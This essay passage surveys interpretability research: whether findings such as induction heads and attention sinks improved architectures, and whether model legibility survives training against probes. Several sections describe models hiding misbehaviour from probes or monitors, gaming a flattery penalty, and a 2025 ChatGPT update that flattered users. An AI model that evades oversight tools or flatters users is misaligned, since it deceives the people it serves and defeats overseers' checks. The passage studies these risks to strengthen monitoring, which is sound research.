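That might tempt governments or buyers to reward clean neurons, which would bring back the problem of cosmetic legibility. Developers have had little reason so far to make neurons look readable, so the measurements are probably more trustworthy than they would be if money depended on them. When Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, asked whether a network's cleanliness could become a formal benchmark, Cammarata said this wouldn't be difficult, but his essay warns against optimising such a score directly.

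## Have findings from interpretability improved models?

The architectural changes that seem to have made InceptionV1 readable came before anyone could interpret the network well. In the insight route, the understanding comes first. In an online argument about AI risk, a skeptic of this route asked for one major advance that interpretability research had decisively influenced. Another participant cited Hyena, a 2023 language model design that drew on research into induction heads.

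Designers can cite a finding they didn't need. So it also matters how large the gain was, and whether ordinary experiments would have produced it anyway.

### How induction heads continue a pattern

A model given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" predicts "sat" next, because "sat" followed "cat" the first time. Two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction together. The first copies information about the previous token into each token's activations. The second, called the induction head, attends to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. In this example, it attends to the first "sat" and raises the probability of "sat" as the next word. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence the model has never seen.

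Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might explain most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. In the transformers they studied, the heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. Changing the architecture to shift when the heads formed also shifted when the improvement happened. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

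Later researchers partly confirmed and partly revised this account. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports experiments in which removing the 1% or 3% of heads that best matched earlier patterns was tested on large models, and concludes that induction heads are essential for learning from examples in a prompt. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found other heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

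### From a circuit to a design test

In 2022 some researchers were trying to replace attention because its cost grows with the square of the text's length. One candidate was the state space model, which carries a summary of fixed size through the text:

xᵢ = A·xᵢ₋₁ + B·uᵢ  
yᵢ = C·xᵢ + D·uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at position i, xᵢ is the summary, yᵢ is the output, and A, B, C and D are learned weights. The computation required grows almost in proportion to the length of the input, but these models predicted language worse than transformers did.

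Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two toy tests to find out why. In the induction test, a special marker appears twice in a random sequence, and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and then has to answer "2" when it sees "a" again. These are the scores of two-layer models, in per cent:

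| Design | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |

S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state space models. Fu and colleagues concluded that such models had trouble remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens far apart. They designed H3 to do both:

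output = Q × long(short(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three lists of numbers computed from the input, as in attention. The short memory holds the last few tokens, so the "a" before "2" is still available when the model reads "2". The first multiplication stores "2" in the long memory only if it followed "a", and the second retrieves it when "a" appears again.

Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. A transformer reached a perplexity of 20.6 (lower is better), and the state space models reached:

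| Design | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

H3 improved on the older design by 3.0 points without attention, but by only 0.2 when both designs had two attention layers. Attention is already good at recall, so those layers probably supplied most of what H3 was designed to add. Researchers had tried such hybrids before H3, and an engineer who knew nothing about induction heads could have gotten nearly the whole gain by adding attention layers to the older design.

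*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) made the tests harder, for example by using larger vocabularies, and described them as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". Hyena combines long filters, which mix information from the whole text, with multiplications like H3's. At 335 million parameters, it matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training compute. On sequences of 64,000 tokens, its layers ran about 100 times as fast as optimised attention.

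### What became of H3 and Hyena

A stronger comparison removed most of that apparent success. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained these designs alongside transformers with more modern components. At about 360 million parameters, Hyena's perplexity was 10.07, worse than the transformer's 9.44, though Hyena used about 19% less compute. If all the loss is reducible and α is 0.05, Hyena would need about 1.4 times the transformer's compute to match it.

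Recall was still the main problem. On average, 82% of the gap between the new designs and transformers came from words that a model could predict by recalling an earlier phrase, though these made up only 6.4% of the text. On those words, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

H3 and Hyena had passed the recall tests because the tests were too easy. Each test asked one question, at a fixed place in the sequence, with a small vocabulary. Real text can require many recalls over varying distances. Hyena's filters stay the same whatever the input, so they handle varying distances inefficiently, while attention can find a match at any position. The paper introduced a harder test with several questions per sequence. Its hybrid models, which applied attention selectively depending on the input, closed 97.4% of the gap.

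Interpretability contributed less to these designs than their citations might suggest. Fu and colleagues took the associative recall test from a 2016 paper, and research on the problem goes back to 1969. Induction heads gave designers a reason to think the test mattered for language models, which helped them find a real weakness. But passing the test didn't show that they had fixed it.

Current hybrids use some of the same ingredients. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, three quarters of the layers use a design called Gated DeltaNet and the rest use full attention, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). Gated DeltaNet keeps a memory of fixed size. When it reads a new pair of key k and value v, it stores the error

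v − Sᵀk

where S is the memory and Sᵀk is the value it would already recall for that key. A short filter over four tokens supplies local order. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes a newer version that can alternate with attention over a limited window, which handles exact local comparisons and retrieval. The resemblance to H3 is clear, but short filters and multiplicative gates also have other origins, so the resemblance doesn't prove that induction heads led to these models.

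### Attention sinks and endless text

The second finding began with a failed attempt to save memory. A chatbot has to store keys and values for every earlier token in a conversation, so it needs more memory as the conversation gets longer. Storing them for only the most recent tokens would limit memory use, but models stopped working as soon as the first few tokens were dropped.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found the reason by plotting where attention heads looked. Beyond the first two layers of Llama-2-7B, heads gave a great deal of attention to the first token, whatever it was. They called such tokens attention sinks and traced them to the softmax function, which turns a head's scores x into weights:

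weightᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so the head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it. If a program deletes the first token, the weights on the remaining tokens change abruptly.

Xiao and colleagues kept the first four tokens permanently and let the others expire. They tested this on a book of 65,000 tokens, using Llama-2-13B with room for 1,024 tokens in every case:

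| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

The line breaks worked almost as well as the original words, so the position of these tokens mattered much more than their meaning. With this method, models could process four million tokens without breaking down. The method was up to 22.2 times as fast as recomputing the recent tokens at every step, the only workable alternative. But it doesn't give a model a longer memory, since the model still can't use text it has discarded.

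This is the clearest case here of people improving a system by looking inside it. The comparison used the same model and the same amount of memory, and the diagnosis led directly to the solution. The failure was obvious, so someone might have found the solution without the diagnosis, perhaps quite soon, by experimenting with which tokens to keep. The finding let existing models run on long inputs with fewer computing resources, but it didn't make them better at reasoning or recalling facts.

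### Building in a place for unused attention

If heads need somewhere to put unused attention, designers can provide it. One proposal, off-by-one attention, adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

weightᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

Suppose a head gives each of three tokens a score of −3. Ordinary softmax gives each token a weight of 33%, while the modified version gives each about 4%, so the head can put little weight on all three.

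OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a similar term learned separately by each attention head, citing both off-by-one attention and attention sinks, but gives no separate figure for its benefit. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) mentions reports that the term made training more stable. In smaller experiments, a built-in sink changed where attention went but did little for performance. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with a dedicated sink token, which reached a perplexity of 18.01 with that one token, compared with 18.05 for an ordinary model that kept its first four tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports comparable performance across several designs with learned sinks or biases.

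Researchers still disagree about why sinks exist. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and describes several theories, including one that sinks are useful because they stop information from different tokens mixing too much. The term in gpt-oss may not replace everything a sink does. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that gpt-oss still relies on very large activations at the first token, because its built-in sink can absorb attention but can't supply information. Engineers adopted the change without settling these questions, which supports the argument that improving a model takes less understanding than showing it is safe.

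### Gated attention

The largest reported gains came from multiplying the output of attention by a gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants for Alibaba's Qwen team. Their best design computes

Y′ = Y × σ(XW)

where Y is the output of the attention heads, X is the current token's activations, W is a set of learned weights, and σ produces numbers between 0 and 1. A head with nothing to contribute can close its gate instead of sending its attention to the first token.

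They trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens each. These are some of the results:

| Design | Attention on the first token | Perplexity | MMLU (academic knowledge, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| No gate, more attention heads | not reported | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| Separate gate for each number | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
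| Separate gates that can't fall below one half | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

The fairest comparison for the best gated design is the model with more heads, because both add 201 million parameters. Under the same assumptions as before, the gated model would need about 70% as much compute to reach the same loss. Using one gate per head gives most of the benefit and adds only 1.6 million parameters.

The gates in the last row can't fall below one half. They left the first token with nearly as much attention as before but still delivered almost half of the improvement in perplexity, which suggests that part of the gain doesn't depend on removing sinks. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to greater expressiveness. Ordinary attention applies two linear steps in a row, which can do no more than one linear step of limited capacity, and a gate between them lets the combination do more.

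The gain was smaller in a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, with the number of parameters held equal. Perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130, equivalent to saving about 9% of the compute. Gates also let a deeper model train at a high learning rate that made its ungated counterpart fail. After the models' context windows were extended to 128,000 tokens with a standard method, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long texts, compared with 31.7 for the ungated one. Before the extension, the two had scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens.

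Alibaba has adopted the gates in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, so this research clearly reached major models, but it is harder to say how much credit interpretability deserves. Su and colleagues trace gated attention to a 2023 paper that proposed it to help heads do nothing. Qiu and colleagues, however, started from the fact that gates were common and poorly understood, and they used attention sinks mainly to explain their results. Others had already added gates to attention and seen improvements, including in DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention. I think gated attention would probably have arrived at about the same time without research on sinks, though perhaps with a worse explanation of why it worked.

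### Compression and debugging

Research on sinks has also helped with quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 values. If activations range from −1,000 to 1,000, evenly spaced values are about 8 apart, and an activation of 2 rounds to zero. A few extreme activations can therefore make all the others much less precise. In Qiu and colleagues' models, the largest activation in each layer averaged 1,053 without gates and 94 with them.

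Two changes to softmax have made it easier to store models at low precision. Su and colleagues describe a "clipped" version that stretches the weights slightly and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1, so a head can give a token a weight of exactly zero without producing extreme scores. Models trained with it kept their performance and could store activations in eight bits without further adjustment. In another experiment, off-by-one attention cut the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3% and made four-bit storage workable. Both methods require training the model with the modified softmax, so they don't help with most existing models.

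These are good examples of analysis making models more efficient, because researchers identified a cause and removed it. Many other projects have similar aims. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 200 papers on finding and changing the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, with efficiency as one of three main goals. They argue that scaling is running into bottlenecks and that further progress has to come from understanding models' internal mechanisms. Qwen's gates only modestly support this prediction.

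Interpretability has a less impressive public record in debugging. Eric Ho thought interpretability tools might have traced what went wrong in the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to Chris Potts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, OpenAI found the causes through informal analysis and corrected them with better training and a new system prompt. As far as the public knows, this did not require identifying a circuit.

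### Studies of the field's influence

Individual cases can mislead because people remember the successes. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues looked at the wider record in language research in *From Insights to Actions* (2024). They built a network of about 185,000 papers around two leading conferences and surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability or analysis.

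Mosbach and colleagues found that interpretability papers were widely cited, mostly by people outside the field. The ten most-cited ones strongly influenced some outside papers, and more than a third of those proposed new methods. This contradicts the claim that interpretability research leads to nothing new. But interpretability work did not strongly influence 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the field. They conclude that the papers introducing the most influential models and methods cite interpretability findings but are not driven by them.

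The survey results were similar. Most respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without this research, but still possible. Respondents who knew the field best tended to rate its effect on progress lower. Of all respondents, 72% called it very important for work on bias. The question covered five areas, and the one most often rated not important was engineering large language models, at 31%.

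The study probably undercounts interpretability's influence in some ways and overcounts it in others. It left out several large machine learning conferences and the blog posts where much interpretability research appears. But it also defined interpretability very broadly, including most work analysing how models behave, so some of the influence it counted didn't come from studying their internals. It used software to identify influential citations, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who wasn't also a researcher.

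Potts, who thinks sceptics are unfair to the field, credits research on induction heads with improving H3 and a related design called Based, and studies of attention sinks with "numerous fundamental improvements". His assessment also depends on the definition of interpretability, in which he includes informal analysis based on intuition and experiments. By that definition, nearly every careful engineer does some interpretability research, and the field's contribution is enormous. The list of successes is much shorter if the term covers only work that lets people say what a network computes.

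Sharkey and colleagues were more cautious than Potts. In January 2025 they listed better training and better use of trained models among the field's goals, and judged that the field still had "considerable distance to cover" on most of them. They also noted that developers can create a capability without understanding how it works. Goodfire's 2026 result on hallucinations suggests the field may be getting closer to these goals, but it concerns only one fault, and Goodfire sells the method.

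### Compared with trial and error

Ordinary experiments are a strong competitor to interpretability because they take fairly little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. One of Qiu and colleagues' models used 2.54 billion parameters for each token, so a run of 400 billion tokens took about 6 × 10²¹ operations. At 40% of an H100 chip's top speed, that is about 4,300 hours on one chip. Thirty such runs would take about 130,000 hours, or 6% of the 2.1 million hours that OpenAI needed to train gpt-oss-120b. A large developer can easily try 30 variants and keep the best without knowing why it works better.

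That makes it hard to attribute large capability gains to interpretability. H3's advantage almost disappeared when designers added attention, Hyena fell behind better transformers, and gates were already in use for other reasons. The solution for endless text depended most directly on internal analysis, but it saved memory and computing time without making models more capable. To support their case, people who fear acceleration need a large gain that ordinary experiments would not soon have produced, and none of these findings provides one. The findings do modestly support the hope that interpretability will pay for itself, since companies adopted some of the results.

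AI agents that run interpretability experiments could change this estimate, because analysis takes a lot of skilled labour, while trying out architectures takes a lot of compute. As an invented example, suppose an analysis project costs $90,000 in staff time and $10,000 in compute, and an architecture search costs $50,000 in staff time and $250,000 in compute. If agents did nine tenths of the staff's work at negligible cost, the total for the analysis project would fall from $100,000 to $19,000, and the total for the search from $300,000 to $255,000. If real costs are similar, developers will have reason to do much more analysis, even if few projects lead to improvements.

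Agents would also make it easier to generate ideas for ordinary experiments, and someone would still have to pay for training runs to test what the analysis suggested. An agent might even find and correct a fault inside a model without any person learning how the model works. Interpretability experiments could then speed up capability progress more than they have so far, while people's understanding of the models stayed much the same.

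## Does legibility survive being trained for?

Developers who find interpretability tools useful will want to use them during training. The model could then learn to score well on the tools without becoming easier to understand. Researchers have tested this by changing network architectures and by rewarding models for what a probe detects in their activations. The models often stayed readable, but in the most successful cases the researchers had limited what training could change.

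### Softmax linear units

An early attempt at Anthropic aimed to give each concept its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the rule that neurons apply to their sums with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x is the list of values in one layer and softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1, as it does in attention. The function multiplies each value by its weight, so large values suppress small ones:

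| Input | Output (approximate) |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

A concept with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a concept spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore favors giving important concepts their own neurons.

To test whether SoLU makes neurons easier to interpret, researchers examined 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They called a neuron interpretable if, within a minute or two, they could find one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the share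 was 42% with SoLU and 33% without. The gain may have been smaller there because larger models have more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

A model with SoLU alone performed only as well as an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller. Making up the difference with the same training text would take about 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters, and compute would rise by roughly the same factor. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by following SoLU with a normalisation step that rescales a layer's values to a standard spread. SoLU models then performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and training slowed by less than 1%.

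But normalisation can also undo what SoLU does. Suppose a concept produces the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) across four neurons. SoLU shrinks it to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). Normalisation then subtracts the average and divides by the spread, which restores (1, −1, 1, −1). A concept spread over many neurons can therefore still reach the next layer, even though its values in SoLU's output are faint enough to look like unimportant background activity.

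The researchers looked for this by comparing weak activations before and after normalisation. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples and found that the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalisation. He knew which examples were which, so the check was informal, but he thought the effect was too striking to be a result of bias.

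The blinded test missed the problem because it covered only the strongest activations, and only before normalisation. The researchers later added a warning that this measure is probably a poor guide for designing architectures, particularly once designers try to make strong activations clean. They had only chosen a design that did well on the measure and had not trained a network on it, but ordinary training used the route that the design left open.

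Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand first-layer neurons that they couldn't before. They also suspected that part of the recovered performance came from the features that normalisation let through. If so, the compute ratio of about 1 applies to a partly legible model, and the ratio for a model that actually confines each concept to one neuron might be closer to 1.4 or 2.

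### Legibility scores for random networks

A more basic check on a measure of legibility is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* for the automatic scores commonly used with sparse autoencoders. To produce these scores, a language model describes a feature based on text that activates it, then uses the description to identify where else the feature is active. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

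In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, although the gap was wider for small models. The score does measure something, because it fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced the model's representation of each word with fresh noise. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has the sparse structure autoencoders are built to find, since any one concept is rare, and that a random network may pass this structure on.

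Features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while features in the deeper layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as they should if they represent more abstract ideas. The automatic score did not reflect this difference because a description such as "the word *table*" can describe a single-word feature perfectly. A developer paid for a high score could therefore do well with thousands of features that each detect one word.

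This makes recent scores harder to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that a language model's descriptions of neurons in a sparse network were accurate enough to classify 86.6% of new examples correctly, compared with 56.5% for a small dense network and 50% for guessing. A dense network as wide as the sparse one scored 66.7%, so sparsity helped. Testing an untrained network with the same sparsity would show how much of the 86.6% depends on training. Tests that remove a neuron and measure the damage to predictions, like those of Tigges and colleagues, are more demanding, because an untrained network makes no useful predictions to damage.

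### A probe as a reward

Goodfire's work on hallucinations put much more direct optimization pressure on a measure. A probe can estimate from a model's activations whether a claim is false, and developers can train with that estimate in two different ways.

If developers add the probe's score to the loss and pass gradients through the probe, the gradients specify exactly how to change the activations to improve the score. The model may then keep making false claims and just represent them differently. Developers can instead use the score as a reward. The model writes several answers, the probe scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This still puts some pressure on the activations to change, but no gradient through the probe specifies how.

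In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) removed most of the remaining incentive by running the reward probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text written by the model in training, and the probe takes the copy's activations as input. Since training never changes the copy, the model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not how it represents its claims internally.

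The experiment used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, and questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, labelled claims as supported or false, and the researchers trained probes to predict those labels. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then rewarded good retractions and corrections.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

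| Source | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without help | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with the false claims themselves | 13 |

Running the trained model without the probes would give only the 10 points. The full figure also depends on generating 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and choosing the best. Even the untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 30% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. So interpretability helped more here by checking answers as the model wrote them than by changing what the model learned.

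Other abilities barely changed. Across ten standard tests, the largest drop was from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU's academic questions, while the score on GSM8K's mathematics problems rose from 72.3% to 73.0%. The model still made about 63 factual claims per answer, so its gain in accuracy didn't come from making fewer claims.

The probes also kept working after training. In the one training run tested, the reward probes chose corrections as well from the trained model's own activations as from the frozen copy's. When the separate claim-flagging probes flagged a claim by the trained model, they were right about 85% of the time, and they caught 56% of its false claims.

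This is encouraging, but the frozen copy makes it a fairly easy test of whether a model's internals stay readable, because the probe was in effect judging text using the original model's knowledge. A participant in the discussion of Neel Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* pointed out that the reward models developers have long used are much like probes on a network's last layer. A frozen copy can't detect a falsehood when doing so requires knowledge that only the trained model has, or a motive that leaves no trace in the text. The method therefore suits hallucinations better than concealed goals.

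The evaluation wasn't fully independent either, because Gemini both labelled the examples for the probes and graded the results. Any consistent mistake would have affected both the labels and the grades. The researchers checked many of the labels by hand.

Developers have a strong financial reason to use such methods anyway. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, while using Gemini to judge the same answers would have cost about $344,000. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the labels for a reward probe cost about $2.43.

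### Where the pressure goes

Critics of Goodfire's plan to select what a model learns object that training pressure will move to the parts of the model nobody understands. One compared the plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. On this view, selecting lessons by their labels is safe only if the labels are correct and cover everything the model might learn.

A formula from a later Goodfire paper helps to show what worries them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe subtracting a concept's score s from the reward r:

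r′ = r − λs

Suppose the people who rate answers slightly prefer flattery, so that r = quality + 0.5 × flattery. If λ is 0.5 and the score detects all the flattery, the two terms cancel and the model gains nothing by flattering anyone. But if the score misses some of it, then

r′ = quality + 0.5 × undetected flattery.

The correction has left a reward for exactly the flattery that the tool can't see.

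Goodfire replies, as Nanda does, that it may be easier for a model to learn to give better answers than to learn a form of flattery the tool misses. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with traits such as overconfidence, which they taught to an eight-billion-parameter model by rewriting 5% of its training examples. Subtracting a score for the trait from the reward substantially reduced the traits. Preventative steering also did so, as did prompting the model to show the trait during training, which works on the same principle. Removing the relevant tokens from the training data was less reliable for broad traits. The researchers measured the traits in the model's responses, so the training had not merely lowered the score.

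Critics are right that legibility doesn't always survive being trained for. Penalising signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning or activations has sometimes hidden the signs without ending the misbehaviour, as Wehner and Fritz note in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025).

Their own experiment had a less expected result. A model with one billion parameters wrote five replies to each of many toxic comments. Either probes or an ordinary text classifier picked the least and most toxic replies, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the least toxic. They then tested probes that had taken no part in the training, and fitted new ones to the trained model. The accuracy figures give the chance that a probe scores a toxic reply higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing:

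| What picked the replies | Toxic replies after training | Accuracy of held-out probes | Accuracy of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training the model on the text alone made toxicity harder to read from the activations than training on probes did, even though the maxim against training on interpretability signals allows training on text. The result comes from one small model and one run per method, so it may be partly chance. But it suggests that developers can't assume a model's internals stay readable just because they never trained on them.

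When Wehner and Fritz passed a penalty directly through the probe instead, it worked poorly. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the rate of toxic replies to 38%, and the penalty brought it down only to 35%. The probes used for the penalty were also slightly less accurate after fine-tuning with it than without it.

Updating the probe as the model changes can make a direct penalty much more effective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed and updated probes in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. With fixed probes, the penalty fell to zero while the models kept helping with harmful requests. Updating the probes made harmful answers much rarer. In a separate test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, and other abilities changed little.

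New probes could still detect dishonesty in the trained models almost perfectly, and harmfulness about as well as before. Nanda had guessed that updated probes would improve behaviour more but would eventually make the model hard to probe. He was right about behaviour, and the damage to new probes has not yet appeared. But his concern was about sustained pressure, and the experiment limited how far the model could move from its original behaviour. The main test also used examples from existing datasets, and a probe that recognises a harmful answer there may not recognise a model's own attempt to conceal something.

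The improved behaviour was sometimes strange. When a user asked how to make a bomb, one model said a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers to harmful requests were garbled text, and explicit refusals were rare. The probe could penalise harmful answers but gave no signal about what a good answer looks like, a problem the honesty training didn't have.

### Different tools for training and testing

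Goodfire proposes to preserve an independent check by training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, so McGrath suggests sparse autoencoders and similar methods. A developer needs to test a model thoroughly only once before release, so it can use slower tools, such as AI agents that investigate the model or activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

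Two tools can look independent and still fail on the same models. Suppose researchers have 100 models with known faults, and each tool catches 90 of them:

| | Faults the training tool catches | Faults the training tool misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 90 | 10 |
| Caught by the testing tool | 88 | 2 |

The testing tool catches 90% of faults overall. But if developers use the training tool to remove every fault it can find, only the ten it misses remain, and the testing tool catches two of those. If the tools' failures were unrelated, the testing tool would catch about nine. Researchers therefore need to measure a testing tool's success on models after developers have removed the faults the training tool can find.

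McGrath concedes that the most successful interpretability tools so far all assume that models represent information as a few active directions from a large dictionary. They could all miss a computation that takes some other form. He has more hope for activation oracles because they can express more kinds of relationship. But that flexibility also means that a language model describing activations may report thoughts that aren't there, as with natural language autoencoders. McGrath calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run. He and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, acknowledge in Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop* that the methods probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

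Separate training and evaluation tools also need separate data. Wehner and Fritz used different examples for their training and held-out probes, but labelled both sets with the same classifier. If it had failed to detect sarcasm, for instance, every probe could have learned the same mistake. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) offers a more developed example of separation, for models of tabular data. AI agents improved the models using 43 interpretability tests, and the researchers kept 157 other tests for the final evaluation, though new tests can't reveal a flaw that both sets share.

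Developers also have to limit how often they use the final test. Suppose it passes a faulty model 20% of the time. If a developer makes ten faulty versions, each with an independent chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes is training on the test, even without computing gradients from the test results. An outside assessor could prevent this by reporting the first result and saying how many versions it tested.

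Checking the testing tools is difficult too. Researchers usually train a behaviour into a model on purpose and see whether a tool finds it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tried four interpretability techniques on 61 such models. Even when a behaviour was equally strong, the training method and data strongly affected how easily the techniques could read it. A tool that finds every behaviour trained in on purpose might therefore miss a similar one that arose in another way.

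### When models stayed readable

Models stayed readable when changing their internal representations did little to improve their reward. Goodfire's frozen copy and Wehner and Fritz's choice between finished replies both met this condition. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) used a probe to select training examples and rank the model's candidate outputs. That probe also stayed accurate after fine-tuning, with scores between 0.93 and 0.99, but it worked less well outside the dataset, model and settings it was trained for.

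It also helped if the model could easily do what the developers wanted. Gemma could retract a claim it was unsure of, which was probably easier than finding a falsehood that the frozen copy would accept. When researchers updated the probes, they could also penalise activations directly without making dishonesty or harmfulness unreadable, at least while they kept the model close to its original behaviour.

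Legibility was less likely to survive training when a model could improve its performance in ways the legibility measure missed. Normalisation made this possible in SoLU models, much as information can leak through the concept scores in a concept bottleneck. Fixed probes failed similarly, because the penalty could disappear while the behaviour stayed. Researchers found the problems with SoLU and fixed probes by measuring something else, such as weak activations or the model's actual answers.

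A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* suggests storing what a model learns in a form people can read. In the commenter's example, an automated process improves the model's written instructions without changing its weights. At the end, people read the instructions and decide whether to accept them, edit them or start again. The process favors clear instructions because the model has to follow them, but the commenter concedes that a sufficiently capable model might follow instructions that people can't understand.

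None of these experiments trained a frontier model for a long time on a task that rewarded honest behaviour clearly less than concealed misbehaviour. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might eventually make evading their probe easier than learning to be accurate.
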